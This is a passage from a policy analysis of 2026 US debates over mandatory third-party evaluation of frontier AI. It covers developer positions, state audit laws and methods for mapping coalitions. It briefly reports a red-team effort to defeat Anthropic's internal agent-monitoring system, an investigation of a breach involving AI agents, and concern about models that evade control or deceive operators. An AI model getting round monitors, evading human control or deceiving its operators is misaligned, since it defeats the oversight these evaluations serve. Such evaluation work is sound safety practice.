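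METR, a group that measures what AI models can do on their own, carried out the first at Anthropic in March. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

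The March result is a good argument for the method because one person found real faults in three weeks. But the OpenAI visit shows that evaluators can be called "embedded" and still have little access if the company decides what they see.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive turned the pilot into an ongoing commitment. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can catch up. As a first step, Anthropic committed on its own to giving a team such as METR continuing, employee-like access. The team would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Anthropic can't take his later steps alone, because they require coordination among companies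 in democracies and then among governments worldwide.

Altman answered that employee-like access was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He didn't ask governments in that reply to require it of anyone. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and that details remained to be worked out. Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, named no policy. Charnock and colleagues say Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also signalled general support.

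The effect of the pledges depends on terms that the companies and evaluators still have to agree on. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that embarrass it, and the evaluator would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body and, if that failed, eventually to the government. Under these terms, an evaluator could embarrass a company that ignored a danger but couldn't stop it from releasing a model.

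### The audit laws in Illinois and California

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues), so each developer hires its own auditor. The audit checks whether the developer complies with the section of the law that contains this requirement. That section also requires developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks.

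Anthropic backed SB 315. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that accompanied the company's framework, lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as "transparency legislation" that Anthropic helped to pass. That label understates the law, which goes beyond a duty to publish by requiring developers to hire an auditor.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. The two laws set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such a framework doesn't necessarily make audits mandatory, so the two laws can't be assumed to match the Illinois law.

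OpenAI endorsed both audit bills, along with two other California bills, one on biological threats and one on chatbots for children. It said that it had previously declined to endorse some of the four but had reconsidered because models had improved so quickly. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them, but doesn't identify which. OpenAI published its endorsement in September, on the day Newsom signed the two audit bills, so it is better evidence of what the company was willing to say then than of what it would have done while the bills could still fail.

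### What the developers have said

Anthropic has gone further in writing than the other developers. In his June essay, chief executive Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards. He would accept testing by either a government agency or government-authorised private bodies. Anthropic's policy framework is more tentative. It says there should be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, offers a range of designs, and allows that governments could begin with a lighter one. A large fine would deter a release without blocking it, so a legislator who quotes Amodei may be asking for more than the framework does. The framework also says that a government evaluation function could eventually replace the private evaluators, so it would be wrong to classify Anthropic as supporting only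 private audits.

Anthropic says Congress should pre-empt state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the toughest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law should displace only state rules on the functions that Congress takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Complying with the federal regime would not make a developer immune from lawsuits under state law.

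OpenAI moved later but faster. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the country needs "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", and the company asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds "pre-deployment evaluation gates" to the list. The word "gates" suggests that a model could fail the evaluation, but the phrase doesn't specify whether an official could block its release or the company would only have to complete a test before releasing it.

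According to NDTV, OpenAI wants rules that depend on what a model can do, but says they shouldn't restrict open models, whose developers publish the underlying technology for anyone to download. That leaves a gap in the principle, because a sufficiently capable open model would be as dangerous as a closed one and much harder to withdraw.

OpenAI had long wanted Congress to act instead of the states, and it now says it will support state legislation until Congress does. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that the company's top strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while its president helps fund a political committee that wants to pre-empt the states. Supporting state laws until Congress acts is compatible with wanting a federal law that overrides them.

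On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the criteria at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

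OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations to set the thresholds. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about ten, and lower is better. The figure depends on the text chosen and on how the model splits it into pieces, so two companies' results are comparable only if someone runs the same test on both companies' models. An auditor would be well suited to do this.

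The November statement is more radical than the September post because it raises the possibility of a ceiling on AI itself, but it is less definite about mandatory evaluation. NDTV Profit presents its two principles as shared industry standards, and neither specifies who would judge the safeguards or what would happen to a developer that ignored the result. The September post is still the better guide to what OpenAI wants from Congress.

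The evidence for Google's position is a proposal Hassabis made in July. He wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. Developers would at first share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could then block a release, but someone would have to decide when the tests were good enough, and a reluctant industry could delay that decision for years. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* describes this as potentially "a mandated pause", which is stronger than the words Hassabis used. Altman called the plan "thoughtful", according to Hindustan Times'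 *‘Future is not yet written’*, but that doesn't commit OpenAI to it.

| Developer | Mandatory evaluation | Power to block a release | Pre-emption of state law | Document and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, regular independent evaluation | Yes, to "block or deter", with several possible designs | Only under a strong federal law, and then narrowly | Anthropic, *Advanced AI Framework*, June 2026 |
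| OpenAI | Yes, with common testing standards and independent assessment | Wants evaluation "gates" before deployment | Wants a national law; supports state bills until Congress acts | Lehane's post, 9 September 2026, in The Business Times and Stanciuc |
| Google | Voluntary at first, mandatory once the tests prove themselves | Yes, at the mandatory stage | | Hassabis's post, July 2026, in ITPro |
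| Microsoft | | | | Nadella's general support for embedded assessments, 2026, in Charnock and colleagues |
| Meta | | | | |
| xAI | | | | Musk's reply to Amodei, September 2026, in Yeni Şafak |

The entries for Microsoft and xAI come from their leaders' reactions to embedded evaluators. Nobody searched the policy pages of Microsoft, Meta or xAI for this table. A blank means the position is unknown, and the company may well have published one. Google's position on state law is also unknown, because the reports of Hassabis's proposal don't mention state law and he may not have been speaking for all of Google.

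Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's readers in September that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported outside audits. He seems to be right about those in the top three rows of the table. They disagree about when the duty to be audited should start and what should happen after a bad result, and Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about what should happen to state law.

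Critics close to the White House argue, according to NDTV, that the big companies agree because they want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Anthropic's spending and revenue thresholds, and OpenAI's proposal to cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models, partly address this objection, since a start-up would pay nothing. A company large enough to threaten them would have to start paying just as it caught up, though by then it would be earning or spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

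## The case for leaving evaluation voluntary

Investors in AI start-ups share the White House critics' suspicion of the big developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says it speaks for "Little Tech", the young companies that hope to compete with the likes of Google and OpenAI. It invests in such companies, so it has a direct interest in what rules cost them. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm's fullest account of its programme, urges Congress to punish people who use AI to do harm and to put only light duties on those who build it.

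### What an audit costs, and who pays

An audit takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and managers, and much of that cost is the same whatever the size of the firm. A $2 million audit, for example, would cost a company with revenue of $20 million 10 per cent of that revenue, but a company with revenue of $20 billion only 0.01 per cent. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, says in the firm's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* that audits and impact assessments burden start-ups without much benefit in return. His colleague Collin McCune worries that if the ten biggest laboratories design benchmarks and a regulator approves them, newcomers will have to pass tests their rivals wrote. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion in September, when he said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News'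 *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

The usual reply to the cost argument is to exempt small firms, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act largely does this. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed verifiers, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an Amuse on X commentary otherwise wary of the bill. Companies in the tier below would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Ordinary start-ups are far below the top tier, so the cost argument supports high thresholds much better than it supports having no duty at all.

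Exemptions are less able to protect companies from a shortage of assessors. If only a few assessors have licences, a company that has just grown past the threshold could wait months for an appointment while its money runs out. The annual market studies that the bill would require from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would reveal a shortage but wouldn't end it.

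Hard numbers on the cost of audits are scarce. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate doesn't cover what an audit costs or how the cost varies with the size of the firm, and a16z's roadmap gives no figure either. The reasoning about fixed costs is sound, but without a price nobody can say whether an audit would bankrupt a mid-sized developer or be a minor expense.

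### The race with China

Perault argued in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that if the law regulates how companies develop models, "you literally slow the process of developing models", and American firms lose ground to Chinese ones. In its recommendations for the national AI action plan, a16z cited DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, as a sign of how quickly other countries could catch up.

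President Trump makes the same case more forcefully. On 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He blamed the worry about AI on America's lead and added "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" In another post, he wrote that regulation could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Schwartz, *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*, 2026).

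How much a rule helps China depends on how long it delays a release. A yearly audit needn't delay one, whereas an approval step might delay it by weeks, or by months if the agency is short-staffed. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is good evidence that Chinese developers can catch up. It is poor evidence that evaluation rules would be the reason, because no federal statute required anyone to evaluate a model at the time.

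The events of June 2026 are better evidence for a16z's side. While Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were offline, executives and investors complained that Chinese developers were gaining valuable time, according to Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls*. Nobody has shown that Chinese developers did gain on Anthropic in those three weeks, but the fear was reasonable. However, they were reacting to a sudden order with no published standard. A company could plan around the delay from a test with a fixed deadline.

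An audit might even protect the American lead. Under FRONTIER, large developers' safety plans would have to cover the security of their model weights, and auditors would check that the developers followed them. A Chinese rival would gain far more from stealing a leading model's weights than from a month's delay. OpenAI's Sam Altman has as much to lose to Chinese competitors as anyone, yet he wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He accepted that slowing down has a downside, and he asked the government to help with international coordination.

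### Punishing harm after it happens

Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, so a16z wants prosecutors and regulators to apply existing criminal, civil-rights and consumer law to AI. It would give them more money and expertise, and have Congress fill any gaps they find. Trump went further in September, claiming that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", though CBS News noted that it wasn't clear which rules he meant.

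Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of a16z, argued in a 2024 podcast quoted by Masnick (2026), a critic of the firm, that the time to regulate AI is when things "start happening that do need regulation". He compared regulating AI for dangers that do not exist yet to outlawing cars because somebody might make one that goes 500 miles an hour.

This works well for the harms a16z usually has in mind. Perault doubts that an impact assessment would prevent much fraud, and he is probably right. But the evaluation bills mainly address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which may cause enormous harm or involve no human wrongdoer. Criminal law usually asks what a person intended, which is hard to answer when software agents get round their safeguards and break into another company. Damages are a weak deterrent too. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams,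 points out that limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however large the harm.

Horowitz's principle also sets a condition for regulation, and supporters of mandatory evaluation can argue that the July breach of Hugging Face met it. He could answer that the breach did limited damage and taught everyone a good deal, which is how he would expect a new technology to become safer. They disagree about whether the first really serious accident will be small enough to learn from. The July breach was small enough, but that is little evidence that the next accident will be.

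The roadmap also argues that AI creates no new net risk in cybersecurity because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. That may be true in the long run, but it matters who gets the model first. Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos only to selected companies so that they could strengthen their defences, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Mandatory evaluation before release would give defenders some of the same head start.

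### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are poorly suited to mandatory evaluation. If the Commerce Secretary suspended one, the developer could stop offering it for download, but copies would keep running on other people's machines. Users can also train the safeguards out of a copy, so a good result for the original is weak evidence that the versions in circulation are safe. An official who knows that an approval can't be reversed may refuse every open model as a precaution.

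Support for open models crosses party lines. a16z's *American Dynamism* lists keeping "open source open" among the firm's aims. *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, opposes legal limits on open-source AI and licensing regimes that would entrench incumbents. Among developers, Meta is the clearest example of this support, having built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models. Masnick, citing press reports from June, says Meta was the only American frontier developer that refused to let the administration vet its models in advance. That is some evidence that Meta opposes a release gate, but the company may have had reasons unrelated to open weights, and it signed the White House Accord in September.

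The obvious reply is that open models most need testing before release because nobody can recall them. The evaluator can remove the safeguards, as some users will, and then test the model. Foreign models are a harder problem. Recently Heard describes Chinese open models as almost as capable as some of the most powerful American ones, and much cheaper. An American agency protects very little by holding back an open model if people can download an equally dangerous Chinese one. The roadmap proposes concentrating on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what is already available. That standard is sensible, but applying it requires testing the model.

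### A licence in the wrong hands

An official with the power to block dangerous models can also use it against a company the president dislikes. Of the arguments for leaving evaluation voluntary, this one has the best recent evidence. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later paused the designation, though an appeals court had refused to do so in a separate suit. In June, Anthropic's most advanced models were suspended. Recently Heard reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had become a target of the administration for his views on AI safety and his support for Kamala Harris in 2024.

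A political motive isn't proven. The Commerce Department suspended the models because it worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, a concern Anthropic called a misunderstanding. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said at the time that safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

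Even an administration with good motives can run a licensing system badly. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary order had become an involuntary licensing regime and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. He also wrote that senior officials had fired the new head of CAISI, the government's testing centre, within days of his appointment. Ball still thinks the danger is real and requires action, so a map shouldn't show him as an opponent of regulation.

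All of this happened without a licensing statute, because the administration used powers it already had over exports and military purchasing. Keeping evaluation voluntary would not remove those powers. A statute could set a public standard and a deadline and let the company go to court, and Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a judge before it blocked anything. But unless Congress also removed the old powers, a hostile president might end up with both those and the new ones. The danger is greatest under a bill like MONITOR, where officials could hold a model back by not answering. It is much smaller under a yearly audit, which doesn't give anyone the power to withhold a release.

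### No rule, or one light rule

Most of these actors want some federal law. In its roadmap, a16z warns against inaction and would require developers of the more powerful models to disclose basic facts, such as who built a model, when, and for what uses. It also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control, but doesn't specify whether developers would have to submit their models for testing. Until a16z clarifies this, it belongs under voluntary testing, with a note that this classification might change.

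The firm feels more strongly about state law. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* contends that a patchwork of state laws may burden the big platforms but could "cripple Little Tech". The firm wants Congress to regulate how companies design and build models, while states police harmful uses. Leading the Future, a political committee that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, help to fund, also wants federal law to override state rules. So does Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute, whose *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) says that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it is "a unifying, preemptive statute".

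Maps often group these actors with people who reject every rule, an easy mistake because the two groups sometimes back the same measure. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no federal standard to replace them. Someone who wanted no rules could support it, and so could someone who expected Congress to write a national rule later. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

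An analyst can also ask whether an actor mainly wants a single rule or a light one. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said on a panel in December that pre-emption was "not really an objective" for its own sake and that the aim was a harmonised national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, answered that Congress should match the strongest protections in state law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler's plan could give Schruers a uniform national standard, set at the level of the strictest states. If CCIA rejected it, an analyst could conclude that the association wants light rules as well as uniform ones.

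### Where to put the White House

Broadband Breakfast reports that in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By September Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Between those two statements, his administration ran what looked very much like government approval before release.

The June executive order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet within the month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*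 (2026).

The Accord of September was gentler, and the law firm Crowell & Moring thought the administration had gone "in the other direction" (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). But the signatories agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Accord also acknowledges that its measures could one day become law, as ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* notes.

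One explanation for this record is that Trump objects more to rules that bind him than to control over AI companies. In the post that dismissed guardrails, he boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and would continue to do so. If so, he might accept a bill that gave the Commerce Secretary wide emergency powers but resist one with a fixed standard and a judge. Another explanation is that different officials were in charge at different times. Recently Heard reports that industry leaders couldn't tell who was making the decisions in June. In that case, his position on a bill may depend on who is advising him when it reaches his desk.

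An analyst should therefore give the White House two dated entries: opposed in public to new binding rules (September), and willing in practice to hold back a model at its own discretion (June). The two should not be averaged. The yearly audit and the licensed verifier are halfway between voluntary testing and government approval, so a map that put Trump there would show him supporting the FRONTIER Act, which nothing he said in September suggests.

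## The questions on which the camps divide, and how coalitions are found

A single line from "for" to "against" misplaces even actors far more consistent than Trump, though people still often describe the debate this way. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, described a new battle between "AI regulation optimists and AI regulation skeptics". Transformer's campaign-finance tracker sorts political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", labels that Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, says hide the factions behind the money.

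The camps can be ranked on a single line, from least to most regulation, only if everyone who accepts a strict rule also accepts the milder ones, and here they often don't. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* calls on Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and to pre-empt state laws on the same risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, opposes broad pre-emption, but Keith reports that he told a panel in December that Utah was still considering whether to require audits, and how to do it without expanding government. OpenAI supports more regulation than Fiefia on federal testing but less on state law, so a single line can't place them both, and four separate questions describe the camps better.

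### Who tests?

The sponsors of SAFE want government evaluators, while FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private ones. Contrary to what the developers' reputations suggest, OpenAI is closer to SAFE on this question than Anthropic is. OpenAI wants CAISI to do the testing and also to build up a supply of independent assessors, while Anthropic would start with private evaluators. Alan Butler, the privacy advocate, doubts that existing agencies have the expertise or coordination to oversee AI and suggests a more unified federal structure.

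Matt Schruers of CCIA, the tech trade group, hasn't said who should do the testing. He told the same panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and he suggested borrowing standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If Congress adopted such a standard and CCIA still opposed audits, an analyst could infer that the group probably objects to audits themselves.

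People who distrust private auditors mostly worry about who chooses and pays them, as does Fiefia. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators only if the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian agency's summary of reports by Reuters and Politico. That is a small concession to these critics, and assigning evaluators at random would be a much better one. The best evidence would come from giving officials and private evaluators the same model and comparing what each group finds.

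### Must release wait for the result?

This question covers two duties, to test a model before release and to obey the result. Safety and consumer groups clearly ask only for testing in their September letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. Politicians are often vaguer. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants "robust third-party evaluation requirements", and Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. It is unclear from either remark whether a company could release a model that had failed.

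OpenAI's answer seems to have changed. In June it proposed compulsory evaluation by CAISI but wrote that the agency's role was "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). By September, according to Stanciuc's summary, it wanted "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates". Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developers intended. If the gates test only for alignment, they might stop a model that deceives its operators but let through an obedient one that can help design a weapon.

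Anthropic's draft leaves the decision to a judge. Mehr News reports that the draft would give an evaluator who found an immediate danger 72 hours after finishing the evaluation to warn the Commerce Department. The model might then stay available until the judge ruled. Supporters of a licence would find that too slow for a model that has already been released.

Opponents of a release gate mainly fear delay and political misuse. The administration's June reversals over Anthropic's models, which Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called "volatile", gave them good reason. A deadline might win some of them over, if developers could release a model when the agency hadn't acted in time. But supporters of MONITOR would then lose what they value most in a licence, which is that a model can't be released until officials approve it. A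 public record of what evaluators flagged before release and what went wrong afterwards could move people on both sides, because it would show whether the tests are good enough to justify blocking a release.

### Does state law survive?

Positions on whether federal law should override state AI laws fall into three groups. CCIA and Leading the Future want a single national rulebook. OpenAI and Anthropic want federal law to override state rules only on the risks it covers, which Anthropic calls a "surgical" approach, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The September signatories, the sponsors of SAFE and Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand.

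Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give Washington the catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to how OpenAI would divide them. But he also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and OpenAI's version of pre-emption would probably override it. An analyst could therefore group him with OpenAI or apart from it, depending on whether the question is about the division of powers or his bill.

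The most discussed concession is a trade of narrow federal rules on frontier AI for broader pre-emption of state law, which Leicht recalls arguing for in *The Night Before Preemption*. A group that cares mostly about catastrophe might accept it. Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, which signed the same September letter, would give up state protections for children and consumers in return for a rule about weapons and runaway models. The trade could therefore divide the coalition that industry most needs to split.

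It is less clear what industry would offer in return. Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would accept audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections. CCIA wasn't among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, although the bill contained much of the pre-emption CCIA wants. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because the office chose whom to quote. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these totals don't settle the dispute either. A list of state laws that place incompatible requirements on the same developer would be more persuasive, though a short list would help the other side.

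### Who is liable?

An evaluation law can protect developers from lawsuits, expose them to new ones or leave their liability unchanged. The SAFE draft would expose them to new lawsuits, while Anthropic, a likely defendant, would leave state-law claims unchanged. The September signatories don't mention liability, although Consumer Reports and Public Citizen presumably have views on it.

The Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care". In ordinary negligence law, a person can sue someone who breaches such a duty and injures them. Under the senators' version, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty that only the Secretary enforces might give an injured company like Hugging Face no new right, so support for a duty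 of care is poor evidence of support for liability.

The obvious bargaining chip is a safe harbour, which would protect a developer that passed its evaluation from some legal claims. It could persuade reluctant companies to accept audits, but it would probably drive away Josh Hawley, who wants stronger liability. It would also make a lenient auditor much more valuable to developers. A milder version would let a court consider the audit as evidence of care without treating it as a defence. If insurers charged audited developers much less, that would suggest the audits were revealing something about risk.

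### Beliefs and coordination

The best-known way to tell coalitions from groups that merely agree is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s and 1990s. They look for actors who share beliefs about a policy and also coordinate to a meaningful degree. They sort beliefs by how hard they are to change:

- Deep core beliefs are general convictions, such as how far a government should intervene in markets. They hardly ever change.
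- Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to one subject. An example is the belief that an outsider must check frontier models because the companies can't judge their own risks. Coalitions form around beliefs of this kind.
- Secondary beliefs concern the machinery, such as whether the audit is yearly. Actors trade these away most readily.

The same question can belong to a different layer for different people, and knowing which layer helps an analyst guess which concessions will work. State law looks secondary for OpenAI. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote of a bias towards "meaningful action over policy perfection" and promised to support state bills until Congress acts. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which sounds more like a conviction about government. OpenAI might trade its position for a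 good federal law, but Fiefia is less likely to, and offering him stronger audits could fail to address his concern.

Some actors want the same policy but don't pass the test for coordination. OpenAI and the sponsors of SAFE both want government testers, but nothing shows that they work together on it. In November more than two dozen House members joined a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues report will help to write and advance AI bills. These members coordinate, but it will not be clear whether they share a policy core belief about evaluation until they have to back a bill.

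*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, applies the framework to the EU AI Act. It groups submissions to a European Commission consultation by the beliefs they express and finds clusters that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Lake cautions that these clusters may not be coalitions, because they show which beliefs go together, not who organised with whom.

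Lake also found that proposals an administrator could carry out, such as oversight duties, survived into the Act more visibly than broad principles. If Congress works the same way, a precise answer to "who tests?" is more likely to become law than a declaration about human control. But Lake compared only the consultation with the finished law, and offers this filtering only as a plausible explanation. Sabatier also designed the framework for disputes that last many years, and the fight over mandatory evaluation has barely started.

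### Claims in common

Discourse network analysis identifies groups from what people say in public. The political scientist Philip Leifeld developed it and applied it to the debate over German pension reform. An analyst collects dated texts, such as news articles and testimony, and marks each relevant statement with the speaker, the organisation, the claim and whether the speaker accepts or rejects it. Two organisations get a link for each claim on which they take the same side, and the analyst usually adjusts for organisations that talk more than others. Dense clusters of links are possible coalitions. Because every statement has a date, the analyst can redraw the network month by month. OpenAI's September gates would show up as new links between OpenAI and people who had wanted them earlier.

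The coalitions an analyst finds depend on how the analyst words the claims. Schruers, Butler and OpenAI have all said that Congress should set a national standard. An analyst who codes only that claim will find a coalition between a tech trade group and a privacy group, even though Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Shared vocabulary can also mislead. The September version of Gage's guide, *The AI Factions*, notes that "accountability" means model evaluations to safety groups, but antitrust cases and subpoenas to populists on the left.

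A looser method uses software to sort people by everything they say about AI. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected about 400,000 tweets from roughly 740 accounts, used an AI model to summarise each account's views, and grouped the summaries into five camps, including "The High P(doom)ers" and "The Open Source Democratizers". This takes little work and covers many people. But most of the camps reflect what people expect from AI, and two people who both expect disaster may still disagree about who should do the testing, or whether to have a ban instead.

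### A small agreement matrix

An agreement matrix is simpler than either method. For each pair of actors, the analyst counts the questions that both have answered and works out the share on which their answers match:

agreement = matching answers ÷ questions both have answered

The example below takes Anthropic's answers from its June framework and OpenAI's from its June blueprint and policy agenda. The SAFE draft represents its three sponsors, and the September letter represents its signatories. CCIA's answer comes from Schruers's December remarks, and Leading the Future's comes from Gage's guide. A dash means the answer is unknown.

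| | Who tests? | Can a bad result stop a release? | What happens to state rules on frontier AI? | Are developers liable for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private evaluators | Yes | Displaced on the same risks only | Yes |
| OpenAI, June | Government | No | Displaced on the same risks only | – |
| SAFE sponsors | Government | Yes | Stricter ones survive | Yes |
| September signatories | – | – | Stricter ones survive | – |
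| CCIA | – | – | One national rulebook | – |
| Leading the Future | – | – | One national rulebook | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both answered three questions and agree on one, so they score 1/3, or 33 per cent. The full set of scores is:

| | OpenAI | SAFE sponsors | Signatories | CCIA | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1/3 | 2/4 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| OpenAI | | 1/3 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |
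| SAFE sponsors | | | 1/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| Signatories | | | | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| CCIA | | | | | 1/1 |

Expressing these scores as percentages is badly misleading. CCIA and Leading the Future get 100 per cent because each has answered only one question and they agree on it. Anthropic and the SAFE sponsors have answered all four questions and get only 50 per cent. If Meta and xAI each published one sentence in favour of a national standard and nothing else, they would also score 100 per cent. The actors who say least about evaluation would therefore look like the most united bloc on the map.

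Printing the fraction instead of the percentage helps, as does leaving out pairs with fewer than three questions in common, but it is better to give the range of scores that the missing answers allow. CCIA and Leading the Future match on one of the four questions and could match or differ on the other three, so their true agreement is between 25 and 100 per cent. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the range is 25 to 50 per cent. The SAFE sponsors and Anthropic stay at exactly 50 per cent, so they might agree more than CCIA and Leading the Future do, even though that pair has a perfect score.

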